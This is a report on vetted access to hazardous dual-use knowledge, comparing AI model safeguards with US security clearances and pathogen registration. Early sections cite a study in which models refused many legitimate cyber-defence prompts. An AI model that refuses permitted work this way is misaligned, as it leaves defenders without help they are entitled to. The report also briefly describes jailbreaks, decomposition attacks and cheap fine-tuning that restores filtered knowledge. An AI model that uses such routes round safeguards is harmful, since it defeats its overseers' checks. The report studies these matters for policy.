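# Vetted access to hazardous dual-use information and AI, and who it leaves out

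## How restricted access works and why AI developers use it

Restricted access means giving hazardous knowledge, materials or tools only to people who have passed some check. Governments apply it to state secrets and dangerous pathogens, scientists have tried it for a few research papers, software companies use it for flaws they have not yet announced, and AI companies now use it for some of their models' capabilities. Much of what they restrict is dual-use information, which can be used for both protection and attack. An access regime is the set of rules for who may use what is restricted, on what evidence and under what conditions. Any regime can fail by admitting someone who intends harm (a false admission) or by turning away someone who does not (a false refusal).

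Suppose a security analyst at a hospital learns that the server with the patient records runs software with a known flaw. Installing the fix would take the server offline for a night, so she first wants to know whether an outsider could use the flaw against the hospital's set-up. She pastes the description of the flaw into an AI model and asks for a test that will break in if the server is vulnerable. An extortionist targeting the same hospital would send the same request. The two cases differ in who runs the server and what happens after the test succeeds, but the text of the request includes neither.

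She can say that she works for the hospital, but so can he. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) places such requests in a "grey zone" where the harm depends on who asks and why, and notes that users can easily make up what they type about themselves. A system that has only the text to go on must treat both people alike. Refusing them leaves the hospital without its test, while complying also allows what Wybitul calls decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a plainly harmful request into innocent-looking questions and collects the answers one at a time.

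There is some evidence that models refuse more often when users say they are authorised. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 legitimate prompts, which student teams wrote while defending live systems at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. They refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students stated their authorisation, against 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned their authorisation more often when the task was sensitive, so the researchers reworded refused prompts to remove the statement. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%, though a second try at a refused prompt may sometimes succeed by luck. The researchers also counted vague and deflecting answers as refusals, and newer models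 may behave differently. Still, a model that simply believed such statements would be worse, since attackers make them too, so evidence of authorisation has to come from outside the conversation.

AI developers have had growing reason to block such requests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also cites companies' own analyses of criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in cyber operations. Blocks that stop these people also stop the analyst, and OpenAI and Anthropic now run programmes that lift some of these blocks for vetted defenders, meaning people or organisations that a company has checked and given access to restricted capabilities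 for protective work.

### Withholding a capability from a model

Whether a developer can lift a block for one person depends on where the block sits. Refusal training puts it inside the model. After the model's main training on text, the developer trains it further on examples of declining hazardous requests. The hazardous knowledge stays in the weights, the numbers that make up the model, and every customer gets the same weights. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) therefore conclude in *Capability-Gated Language Models* that such training withholds as much from a vetted defender as from an anonymous user of the same deployment. The developer can train a second, more permissive version for the defender. In theory, the developer could also give the model verified facts about the user to consider when deciding whether to answer, but Wybitul expects that to be harder to inspect and change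 than a separate filter.

That separate filter is a safeguard classifier, a program that scans requests or answers and blocks those it scores as hazardous. Because it runs outside the model's weights, the developer can relax it for the analyst's account and leave it on for everyone else. But the model keeps its full capability, so anyone who finds a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the safeguards, can use it. Developers also tend to keep classifiers small so that they don't slow down answers, and a small classifier can miss hazardous content that the larger model can interpret.

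Wybitul builds his proposal on such filtering. The system would sort answers into categories of sensitive content, refuse them by default, and open each category to users with the matching credential, from an identity check costing under two dollars to a biosafety certificate. He argues that for requests a model already refuses, this can only be an improvement, because a user who dislikes the check is no worse off than before. That seems right about usefulness, but it holds for safety only if the checks keep out nearly all attackers. He assumes that strict enough checks would do so, and does not test this.

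The third way is to leave the knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text with documents related to biological threats removed. They filtered the text with a keyword list and, in some versions, a classifier that rechecked flagged documents. The filtered models did poorly on questions that stand in for hazardous biology but kept their general abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (further training) meant to put the knowledge back. In a similar experiment at Anthropic, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to chance. It is hard to say how much filtering companies do for the models they sell. Stella Biderman, who worked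 on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies are "incredibly secretive" about it, although OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model mentions filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

Filtering is the most awkward of the three methods for vetted users, because the model never learned the information and the developer has no restriction to lift. A vaccine researcher with perfect credentials gets the same uninformed model as a stranger. The developer can still give her access through an outside source. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, and they suggest in a footnote that a company could connect its model to a restricted database for trusted users only. Their test gives this idea limited support, because they wrote the questions to be trivial for a layperson with the right abstract at hand.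 It shows that the model can read supplied text, but not whether it could reason from supplied papers as a specialist would.

Otherwise the developer needs a second model, and the cost rises with the number of user groups. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) regard separately trained models as the gold standard for access control but prohibitively expensive for frontier models. *No More, No Less* (2026) also rules out a separate model for each user because of the cost.

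Fine-tuning a filtered model can be far cheaper than training a new one. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences, then restored the lost performance by fine-tuning on the missing sequences. For their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took at most about $80 of computing time. Anyone with the weights and the sequences could do the same, including but not limited to a vetted laboratory. For text models, O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to get. They cite a cost of over $200,000 for building the fairly harmless stand-in dataset and tests they used.

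Roland and colleagues try to get several models from one training run. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to a shared core, one for each hazardous subject. During training, virology papers pass through both the core and the virology module. The resulting updates always change the module but only sometimes the core, so much of the virology knowledge ends up in the module. The developer can then turn the module on for a virologist and off for everyone else. For five such combinations of subjects, GRAM used a fifth of the compute needed to train five separate models on filtered data.

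In a trial of GRAM on children's stories sorted by topic, a model with the module for one topic switched off predicted stories on that topic about as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. The figure for a separate model trained on filtered data was 65%. GRAM therefore matched filtering, but neither method removed all ability to predict those stories, probably because general language skill carries over. The gap between filtered and full models widened as the researchers scaled up to 5 billion parameters, which is encouraging, though models of that size are still small. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks. Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, states that it has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and that some dual-use skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

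Cybersecurity seems suited to access that varies by user, since finding a vulnerability takes the same work whether the user means to fix it or exploit it. Vanagas and colleagues developed a method that turns down parts of a small model separately for each user. The setting they chose to suppress cyber knowledge failed on questions they hadn't used to select it, where the measured effect changed sign. They note that developers currently vary access outside the model's weights, through adjusted filters, identity-checked tiers and restricted releases.

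### The parts of an access regime

A developer that can relax a filter for one account still has to decide which accounts qualify. The rules for deciding this have much the same parts whether access is to a virus sample or a chatbot. The right-hand column below shows a hypothetical set of rules for the hospital analyst.

| Part | What it settles | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Who may apply at all | Staff of organisations that run their own servers |
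| Evidence | Which credentials count, such as a clearance, a registration or a verified identity | A passport check, plus the hospital as sponsor: it vouches for her and answers for her conduct |
| Need | Which task calls for this particular capability | Testing the records server |
| Conditions of use | What she may do, where and for how long, often as one of several access tiers with their own checks and blocks | Tests on the hospital's own machines, for one year |
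| Monitoring | What records the provider keeps and who reads them | The company logs her requests, which rules out zero data retention, an arrangement under which it would keep none |
| Withdrawal | What ends her access | She leaves the job, or tests somebody else's server |
| Appeal | Who looks again at a refusal or an expulsion | A member of the company's staff reviews an automated rejection |

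A way to appeal a refusal is probably the easiest part of restricted access to leave out, because people who are wrongly refused usually just give up, while wrongly admitting someone can lead to a widely reported attack. Attackers are rare among applicants, so even a fairly accurate check can turn away many honest people for each attacker it stops.

Evidence and need are separate requirements, though a single application form may cover both. A payroll clerk at the same hospital may have passed the same background check as the analyst and worked there for twenty years, but none of her tasks call for breaking into a server. A contractor who arrives in the middle of an attack has an obvious need, but nobody has checked him yet. The clerk fails the requirement called need to know, which is that a person's task must call for this particular information, however trustworthy the person is. The rule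 applies even to honest people because each additional account is another that a thief could steal and another place where someone could make a mistake. Computer security has the same rule under the name of least privilege, and Roland and colleagues apply it when they propose to match a model's capabilities to "trust and need". By that standard, the analyst should get help with exploits but not with virology, and an exemption that lifted every block on her account would be too broad.

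### Materials, documents and hosted services

How much of this a regime can enforce depends on what it controls. Someone has to ship and store a pathogen sample, and an inspector can visit the freezer and order the sample destroyed, although a living culture can also multiply. A document is much harder to control. The recipient can copy it at no cost and the sender cannot tell how many copies exist, so nearly all the control has to come before release. After that, the regime can rely only on promises and penalties.

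Users of a hosted AI service never hold the model itself. They send requests to the company's computers and receive answers, so the company can log each exchange, restrict what a user may ask, or close an account the same day. This lets the company admit people provisionally, which nobody can do with a document. However, users can keep the answers they have saved even after the company closes their accounts.

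Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download is like releasing a document. O'Brien and colleagues open *Deep Ignorance* by pointing out that nobody can recall the existing copies. The publisher cannot monitor what people do with them, and anyone can delete a classifier that comes with the download. Safety then depends much more on filtering the training data, so the 80-dollar figure matters more for a downloadable model than for one whose weights stay with the company.

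### Giving defenders access first

*Asymmetry by Design*, a June 2025 paper on AI and cybersecurity, proposes that developers plan releases so that defenders gain more than attackers, instead of restricting access first and then exempting defenders. It calls this differential access and sets out three approaches. Under "promote access", for lower-risk capabilities, the developer makes the model widely available and helps defenders adopt it. Under "manage access", the developer checks users and gives them different tiers of access. Under "deny by default", for capabilities comparable to those of a state's own hackers, the developer admits only a select few users and monitors them closely.

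The developer chooses among these by scoring the model's cyber skills on a scale like the UK AI Security Institute's, which runs from no skill to that of a well-resourced state, and using the highest score in any area. It then rates defenders on how securely they can use the capability and how much others depend on them. In a sample set of tiers, large security vendors and operating system makers get the model with minimal safeguards, smaller vendors and security researchers get a partly unblocked version, and everyone else gets the ordinary blocked one. The paper offers all this as illustration and reports no trial.

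The case for restricted access depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. If they can use open-weight models just behind the frontier, steal an advanced model or build their own, a general block mainly hurts defenders, who will be unprepared when the attacks come. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open-weight models lagged the frontier by six to twelve months. The shorter the lag, the less a general block achieves and the more useful a head start for defenders is. If the lag is long, giving defenders early access accounts for more of the risk because their accounts become targets for theft, as O'Brien and colleagues concede.

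The paper also concedes that tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. Hospitals, for example, are frequent targets with little money or staff for security, so they would tend to rate low on the ability to handle a powerful model safely. It proposes reaching them through the vendors and service firms that maintain their systems. That may protect patient records well enough, but the analyst would get a vendor's finished product rather than a model she could ask her own question.

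## Security clearances and the need-to-know rule

The US government decides who may see its secrets in two steps, a process that covers millions of people. Officials first decide whether a person can be trusted with classified information at all. Whoever holds a particular piece of that information then decides whether the person needs it for their work.

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels of secrecy. Officials classify information as Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The White House's *Access to Classified Information* (1995), better known as Executive Order 12968, sets the main rules on who may see this information. Federal employees and contractors need a favourable decision on their eligibility, a signed non-disclosure agreement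 and a need to know.

### From sponsor to access

A person can apply for a security clearance only if an agency, or a company that already does classified work, sponsors them for a job that requires access. *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance*, a guide for employers, says that a contractor can sponsor only its own staff. Under the 1995 order, officials may not request more clearances than the work requires, or request one just to make it easier for someone to move around a secure building.

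Applicants fill in a long questionnaire on topics such as past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. They also give written consent for investigators to obtain their bank records, credit reports and foreign travel records. This consent lasts until three years after their access ends, but investigators may use it only on certain grounds, such as unexplained wealth or credible signs that the person is passing secrets to a foreign power. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations. Its staff check records and, for higher clearance levels, interview people who know the applicant.

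Trained officials then judge the file, a step called adjudication. The Director of National Intelligence, acting as Security Executive Agent, set common criteria for the whole executive branch in a directive known as SEAD 4. Compass Rose Legal Group's *Adjudicative Guidelines (SEAD 4)* lists thirteen guidelines, including allegiance, foreign influence, finances and alcohol. An applicant who fails one can still be cleared. DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) explains that officials weigh favourable and unfavourable information about the applicant's whole life, so someone with old debts may pass if they have been paying them off. But under the 1995 order, officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, an open preference for wrongly refusing applicants over wrongly clearing them.

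People judged ineligible can get a written explanation, reply to it, and appeal to a panel of at least three members, two of them from outside the security field. This process covers only judgements of eligibility, so someone without a sponsor has no decision to appeal.

Applicants who pass the background check sign the non-disclosure agreement, but that doesn't entitle them to any particular document. The White House required that they also need the document for a lawful and authorised government function. The document's holder must check the recipient's clearance and need, and challenge requests that do not look well-founded. The rule therefore relies on ordinary staff to turn down colleagues, sometimes senior ones, who have passed the same background check.

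The government used to reinvestigate cleared people every few years. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated checks of government and public records produce alerts for security staff to review. DCSA retired nearly all periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which answers to the President for vetting reform. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that investigations prompted by alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 within one quarter.

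Slow follow-up on an alert can leave access in the hands of someone who is about to leak, or hold back an employee who is harmless. DCSA could not tell the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, how long it takes on average to remove a person from access after an alert that indicates an imminent threat. Its computer systems do not record that time, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). At a meeting covered by ClearanceJobs, a trade publication, contractors complained that an open alert can stop an employee from moving to a new contract and that nobody will tell them when DCSA will resolve it.

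### How many people, and how long they wait

On 1 October 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). About 2.95 million of them had access. The other 1.29 million, roughly three in ten, had passed the checks but had no current access. Many had been vetted because their posts might suddenly require it.

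GAO gives a larger and later figure of about 5.4 million for 1 October 2022. It includes people eligible for sensitive positions as well as those eligible for access to classified information, so the difference between the two figures does not show how much the cleared population grew. The counts are also unreliable. GAO checked 28 statistics on the size of this population in seven agencies and found 14 inaccurate and another ten incomplete.

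Reported waiting times for clearances depend on how they are measured. For years officials averaged only the fastest 90% of cases, which left out the people who had waited longest. The council began reporting on all cases with its figures for April to June 2026. DCSA officials presented averages for contractors on the same basis. The government's High Risk tier includes Top Secret clearances, and its Moderate Risk tier includes Secret ones.

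| Average days, April to June 2026 | Top Secret or High Risk | Secret or Moderate Risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole process, contractors' staff | 243 | 197 | ClearanceJobs |
| Investigation alone | 82 | 57 | Performance Accountability Council |
| Target for the investigation | 45 | 15 | Performance Accountability Council |
| Preliminary decision to let someone start work | 24 | 11 | Performance Accountability Council |

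For contractors' staff, adjudication now takes longer than the investigation. Adjudication of a Top Secret case takes 126 days on average, against 97 for the investigation, and the gap is wider for Secret cases (117 days against 59). Faster record checks will not help much if files then wait for adjudication.

It is hard to tell whether the system is getting faster. The council reports that investigations have sped up since late 2025, but its two documents for the same quarter give different averages for High Risk investigations on the old measure, 67 days and 60 days. GAO found errors in 36 of the 42 timeliness statistics it examined. Most of the errors came from DCSA's method of dropping slow cases, which made the process from 2020 to 2024 look faster than it was. The official figures also left out the time applicants spent filling in and correcting their forms, which could add up to 15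 days.

Many people can start work sooner. The council estimates that about 80% of workers undergoing vetting can begin after a preliminary decision, though only about half of agencies had supplied data and the figure covers all kinds of federal vetting. Starting work does not by itself give someone access to classified information. The 1995 order allows temporary eligibility for access in exceptional circumstances while the investigation is under way, limited to identified categories of information. An outside specialist called in during a cyberattack might get access this way, but only if an official with the authority to grant it is willing to do so.

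### Why a company cannot apply for itself

A contractor's employee cannot see classified information until the government has cleared both the employee and the company. This rule is in *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a section of Part 117 of Title 32 of the federal regulations (eCFR). A company cannot apply for this facility clearance itself, so a government contracting office or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor it. The access must also serve a legitimate need of the US government or a foreign government.

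A sponsor can put a company forward for a clearance during bidding, before it wins a contract, if bidders must see classified information to take part. This helps firms that would otherwise need a clearance to win the classified work that would qualify them for one. But a new firm still has to persuade a buyer or an established competitor to vouch for it, and an independent researcher with a useful idea but no customer has no route to a clearance.

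A sponsored company must be organised under US or tribal law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of honest dealing. It must name a senior manager, a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. All three need clearances, and the last two must be US citizens. A firm with six employees bears the cost of meeting these requirements to bid on a single contract, while a large defence company can spread it over hundreds.

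A company with foreign owners can still get a clearance. Officials assess whether foreign owners, lenders or customers could influence the company enough to make a clearance contrary to the national interest. If so, the company must reduce that influence. A small foreign stake may require only a board resolution excluding the investor from classified matters. A foreign parent that owns the whole company may have to give its voting rights to cleared US citizens and keep little beyond the profits. DCSA aims to vet 90% of complete applications, including foreign ownership, within 14 days, and to put the required measures in place within 45 days on average. Current waits may differ from these targets.

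Paperwork is another obstacle. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that DCSA receives 1,500 to 1,700 application packages a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. Her article is on a recruitment company's blog, so the figure calls for some caution, but if it is roughly right, a small company with a sponsor can still easily fail on the forms.

The government checks companies much less thoroughly after admitting them. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) found that DCSA carries out under 40% of its required inspections of contractors' facilities. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA conducted over 4,600 security reviews and documented over 800 violations. More inspections would presumably turn up more violations, so these numbers don't show how well a typical cleared company protects secrets.

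### The citizenship rule

With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can be granted access to classified information. The executive order that sets this rule also forbids discrimination by national origin, so naturalised citizens can qualify. Officials will still consider their relatives and property abroad under the guideline on foreign influence.

Agencies may give a non-citizen limited access for compelling reasons if she has special expertise that their mission needs. The access covers only a specific programme, project or contract. She may not see anything classified above the level that the government could release to her country of citizenship, and investigators must be able to examine the last ten years of her life. An agency head or a designated senior official can make exceptions to these conditions for substantial national security interests.

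The exception therefore depends partly on things the applicant cannot change. Suppose two equally skilled engineers have both lived in Boston for twelve years. If one is a citizen of a close ally and the other comes from a country to which the US government releases nothing in their field, only the first can normally get access, regardless of how honest they are. Unclassified work can be a problem too, because showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague may count as a deemed export.

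### Opening reactor secrets to industry

In the 1950s the government gave companies a way to obtain secrets for their own commercial purposes. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own nuclear reactors under licence, but much of the information they needed to design one was still Restricted Data. This is a legal category of nuclear information that is secret from the moment anyone creates it until the government declassifies it. A company considering entering the business might have no government contract and so no official reason to see any of it.

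In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then controlled nuclear technology, began offering companies access permits. The rules are still in Part 725 of Title 10 of the federal regulations. An applicant has to show a potential use in its business, trade or profession for Confidential data on civilian uses of atomic energy, and an actual need in that work for Secret data. The staff who read the documents still require individual clearances, and the company pays the charges.

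The commission thus still checked whether applicants could be trusted, but it replaced the usual test of need. An applicant could cite a commercial reason instead of a government task, and could make the case itself rather than find an agency that wanted its services. The commission could allow this partly because officials could release information by subject, so a utility could learn about power reactors without seeing weapon designs.

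It is hard to say how much the permits achieved. The United States and other countries published a large amount of reactor research at a conference in Geneva in August 1955, and further declassification followed. Companies could then read much of the material they would otherwise have needed a permit to see, so the growth of the civilian industry is weak evidence that the permits worked. Still, the commission showed that a government can give outsiders access to secret material without first making them its contractors.

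### Clearing the people who run infrastructure

Later governments admitted outsiders for a different reason. Intelligence agencies may learn of a planned attack on a power grid or water system run by a city or private company. Executive Order 13549, which President Obama signed in August 2010, created a common programme for sharing classified information with state, local, tribal and private-sector staff. A federal agency sponsors these staff, usually for access up to Secret. State governors can receive classified information without a background investigation once they sign the non-disclosure agreement.

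Another order, in 2015, covered cybersecurity at critical infrastructure companies. Under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *DHS CCIPP*, the Department of Homeland Security can decide whether these companies' staff are eligible for clearances. It also takes on duties much like those of a company's own security officer, which removes one of the larger costs of an ordinary facility clearance. A rural water company, for example, can send one engineer to a classified briefing without running a full security office.

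The hospital analyst may still have trouble using what she hears. Suppose officials tell her that a foreign group is breaking into patient records through a particular remote-access product. She needs colleagues to switch it off over the weekend and her director to accept the disruption, but none of them has a clearance. She can't legally explain the threat, so she has to ask them to take a disruptive precaution on trust. Agencies can avoid this by writing an unclassified version of the warning that leaves out how they learned of the threat. Most defenders can then act on it without a clearance.

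In July 2010, a month before the order, GAO reported a gap between the cyber threat information companies wanted and what they received: only 27% of the private-sector respondents it surveyed were getting timely and actionable information to a great or moderate extent. The survey covered alerts in general, so it does not show how much of the gap came from secrecy, and it does not measure how well the later programme worked. But it suggests why the number of cleared staff is a poor measure of success, since a company can have several cleared employees and still receive nothing it can use before an attack.

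### The Teixeira leak

Jack Teixeira was an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who helped maintain computer systems at an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. He held a Top Secret clearance because the systems carried Top Secret material. From about January 2022, he shared classified information, some of it about the war in Ukraine, with people he knew on Discord, a chat platform. By April 2023, images of documents he had shared had spread across the internet.

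His job required him to keep the network running, but not to read the intelligence on it. In findings released in December 2023, the Air Force Inspector General concluded that the unit had confused access to a classified system with a need to know what was on it. Leaders had encouraged technical staff to attend intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered, which made it harder for colleagues to judge when his curiosity had gone too far.

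Several of them saw him looking at intelligence unrelated to his work and, on one occasion, writing some of it down. Supervisors told him to stop, but people who knew about the incidents did not report all of them to the proper security officials. The Inspector General judged that a full report could have ended the leak several months earlier. The unit also did not properly supervise night shifts, and nobody had passed on the detailed results of his background investigation. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

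Better background checks might have kept Teixeira out, but the findings suggest that the bigger problem was what happened after he got in. The 1995 order relies on an authorised holder to check why the next person needs a document. On a searchable network, people can get the document without anyone handing it over. Unless administrators build the restriction into the system, a clearance can give access to everything at that level, and people are expected to apply the need-to-know rule to themselves.

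Defenders of clearances can reply that keeping out untrustworthy people is only part of the purpose. The Department of Energy's *Adjudicative Guidelines for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Information* treats the holder's self-discipline and integrity as the best protection for secrets, better than any coercive policing. The agreement reinforces this by stating the duty explicitly and warning the signer of legal action. Each holder also has a known identity, an employer and a record of access, which give investigators somewhere to start when a secret gets out.

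The last of these worked in Teixeira's case. The FBI used Discord's billing records to identify him, and logs showed that he had opened one of the leaked documents. Agents arrested him on 13 April 2023, a week after newspapers reported the leak. He pleaded guilty the following year and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Such sentences may well deter others, though nobody can count the leaks they have prevented. They did not deter Teixeira, and the logs that helped convict him were already recording his searches while he was still posting.

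## Registration for work with dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who in the United States may keep and work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. As with classified contracts, the government has to approve both the organisation and each person who will have access. But a laboratory can apply without an agency or contractor to sponsor it.

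Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the rules to an incident in May 1995. Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection, using a false letterhead to present his home as a laboratory. The staff became suspicious when he called to complain about the delivery. Police later found the vials unopened in his car. No law prohibited him from having the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

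Congress passed a law the following year that led to the first registration rules. From April 1997, laboratories had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) before sending or receiving a listed agent, but those that already had one could keep it without telling anybody. After somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores in autumn 2001, the FBI asked the CDC for a list of every laboratory with the bacterium, but the list it got was probably incomplete.

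The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 then barred certain categories of people from possessing listed agents, and a second law in 2002 extended registration to possession and use. According to a U.S. House of Representatives report, the 2002 changes made unregistered possession a crime for anyone. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, or ten for someone in one of the barred categories.

### How a laboratory registers

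The list includes the organisms that cause anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola, toxins such as ricin, and pathogens of livestock and crops. The CDC oversees the agents that threaten people, the Department of Agriculture oversees those that threaten animals and plants, and the two share oversight of those that threaten both people and animals. They must review the list every two years. For human diseases, they consider how severe and contagious the disease is and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. They give heavy weight to economic damage when they consider agricultural diseases.

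An applicant tells the programme which agents it wants, who will have access, what work they will do and in which rooms. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which the laboratory must normally renew at least every three years. Later changes also need approval, and the programme approved 960 in 2024, including 126 new lines of work, according to its annual report (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). The laboratory decides which staff have a legitimate need to handle an agent, while the government checks whether the law allows them to.

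Each laboratory also names a responsible official with the authority to enforce the rules there. This person manages the registration, makes sure staff follow the safety and security plans, and reports any theft, loss or release.

At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered organisations, down from 291 in 2015. Universities made up 36% of them, state and local government bodies 29%, and private non-profit organisations only 5%. The programme received only three new applications in 2024 and approved seven, one of which had been pending since 2019. Such delays are not necessarily the government's fault, because an applicant may take years to build or repair a laboratory.

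Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024, some unannounced. That looks much more thorough than DCSA's oversight of cleared contractors. The programme suspended no registrations and received no reports of theft. Laboratories reported nine losses. They recovered the material in one case and attributed the other eight to record-keeping. These figures are only partly reassuring, because a living culture can multiply, so an inventory of vials may not reveal that someone has taken a little.

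### Control of materials, not information

A scientist needs approval to keep plague bacteria, but not to read or publish a paper about them. The programme comes closest to controlling knowledge when it requires advance permission for a few kinds of experiment, such as some that would make a listed agent resistant to drugs. It received two such requests in 2024 and approved both. Even this permission covers only doing the experiment and keeping the product. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the programme also covers synthetic genetic material only as whole genomes.

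This makes registration an awkward template for AI, where the thing to control is a model's answers. Some proposals would accept laboratory registration as evidence that someone should have access to a less restricted model. Registration shows that officials have checked a named person for work in a particular building. But a computational biologist who never handles pathogens has no reason to register, and approval to work with anthrax is weak evidence that someone needs help with smallpox.

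### The FBI's check on each person

Everyone who will have access must pass a security risk assessment, in which an FBI unit checks electronic records against the categories of "restricted person" in section 175b of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The result is valid for three years. The categories come from the 2001 law, except for two that Congress added in 2004, which cover people acting for a hostile government or a terrorist organisation.

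| Who counts as a restricted person | Basis |
|---|---|
| Someone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | Conduct |
| Someone under indictment for such a crime | Alleged conduct |
| A fugitive from justice | Conduct |
| An unlawful user of controlled drugs | Conduct |
| Someone with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces | Conduct |
| A member or agent of a terrorist organisation | Conduct or association |
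| Someone acting for the government of a country that the US designates as a sponsor of terrorism | Conduct or association |
| A national of such a country who is not a permanent US resident | Nationality |
| A foreign national who is in the US unlawfully | Immigration status |
| Someone whom an authority has formally judged mentally unfit or committed to a mental institution | Medical and legal status |

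Unlike in a clearance decision, a conviction here automatically disqualifies a person, however long ago it was. Such a rule is quick to apply and less open to an official's prejudice, but it doesn't allow for mercy. The 2002 law also lets the government refuse people whom federal agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

The nationality rule excludes fewer people than the one for classified information. A French or Chinese postdoctoral researcher with a valid visa can work with anthrax in an American laboratory, but an Iranian colleague with the same visa and training must first become a permanent resident.

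At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval, down from over 13,000 at the end of 2012. The programme granted 4,210 approvals during 2024, including renewals and multiple approvals for some people who work at several sites. It does not publish the number of people assessed. The FBI identified 18 restricted persons that year, or about one for every 234 approvals. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions, three used drugs unlawfully, one was under indictment and one fell under the mental health category. Four appealed and lost.

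None of the 18 failed because of nationality, but the nationality rule may still exclude people. The categories are public, so a laboratory has little reason to recruit an Iranian researcher for anthrax work and then send her name to the FBI. The same is true of applicants with convictions. We also can't tell from the few refusals how many dangerous people pass.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite an estimate that the attacks caused more than $1 billion in direct economic damage. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades at the US Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

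FBI scientists had matched genetic variants in the spores to a flask in his charge. In 2011 a National Academies committee found that the match was consistent with the flask being the source, but that the science alone could not settle where the spores came from. The FBI also relied on other evidence, including late nights he spent in the laboratory shortly before the mailings. Some scientists still doubt the FBI's conclusion.

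If the FBI was right about Ivins, almost any access regime would have admitted the attacker. He was a citizen with an obvious need for the material and no criminal conviction. He kept his access for years after the FBI began checking the records of laboratory staff in 2003.

The checks that might have done so came later. In 2010 President Obama ordered stricter security for the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse, known as Tier 1, and a federal panel chose 13 agents for this group. Morse writes that the spores' apparent origin in a federal laboratory was important in shaping these rules. Laboratories must assess people's suitability before giving them access to a Tier 1 agent, and keep assessing them afterwards. They must also brief staff every year on how to report suspicious behaviour, and allow only people with specific approval to enter outside normal hours. By the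 end of 2024, 119 organisations held Tier 1 agents.

The limit on out-of-hours access would at least have given a supervisor a reason to ask Ivins what he was doing at night. The suitability assessment might have caught him earlier. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists reviewed his medical records and concluded in 2011 that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if officials had known about it. But the assessment would have worked only if someone had obtained the records and acted on them against a respected colleague. In the Teixeira case, people noticed odd behaviour and did not fully report it. Asking about psychiatric treatment may also discourage troubled staff from seeking it.

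### What registration cost researchers

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (2010), Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure how the two laws affected research. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, leaving out review articles and others that the rules would not affect. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not on the list. They divided the number of papers by the research funding recorded in two databases of US grants. They also tracked who wrote the papers and with whom, and interviewed researchers.

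The field grew after 2002, with more papers each year, new authors and more organisations working together, although authors also left at a higher rate than in *Klebsiella* research. The number of papers produced per million dollars changed strikingly. The averages are from Morse, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
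|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

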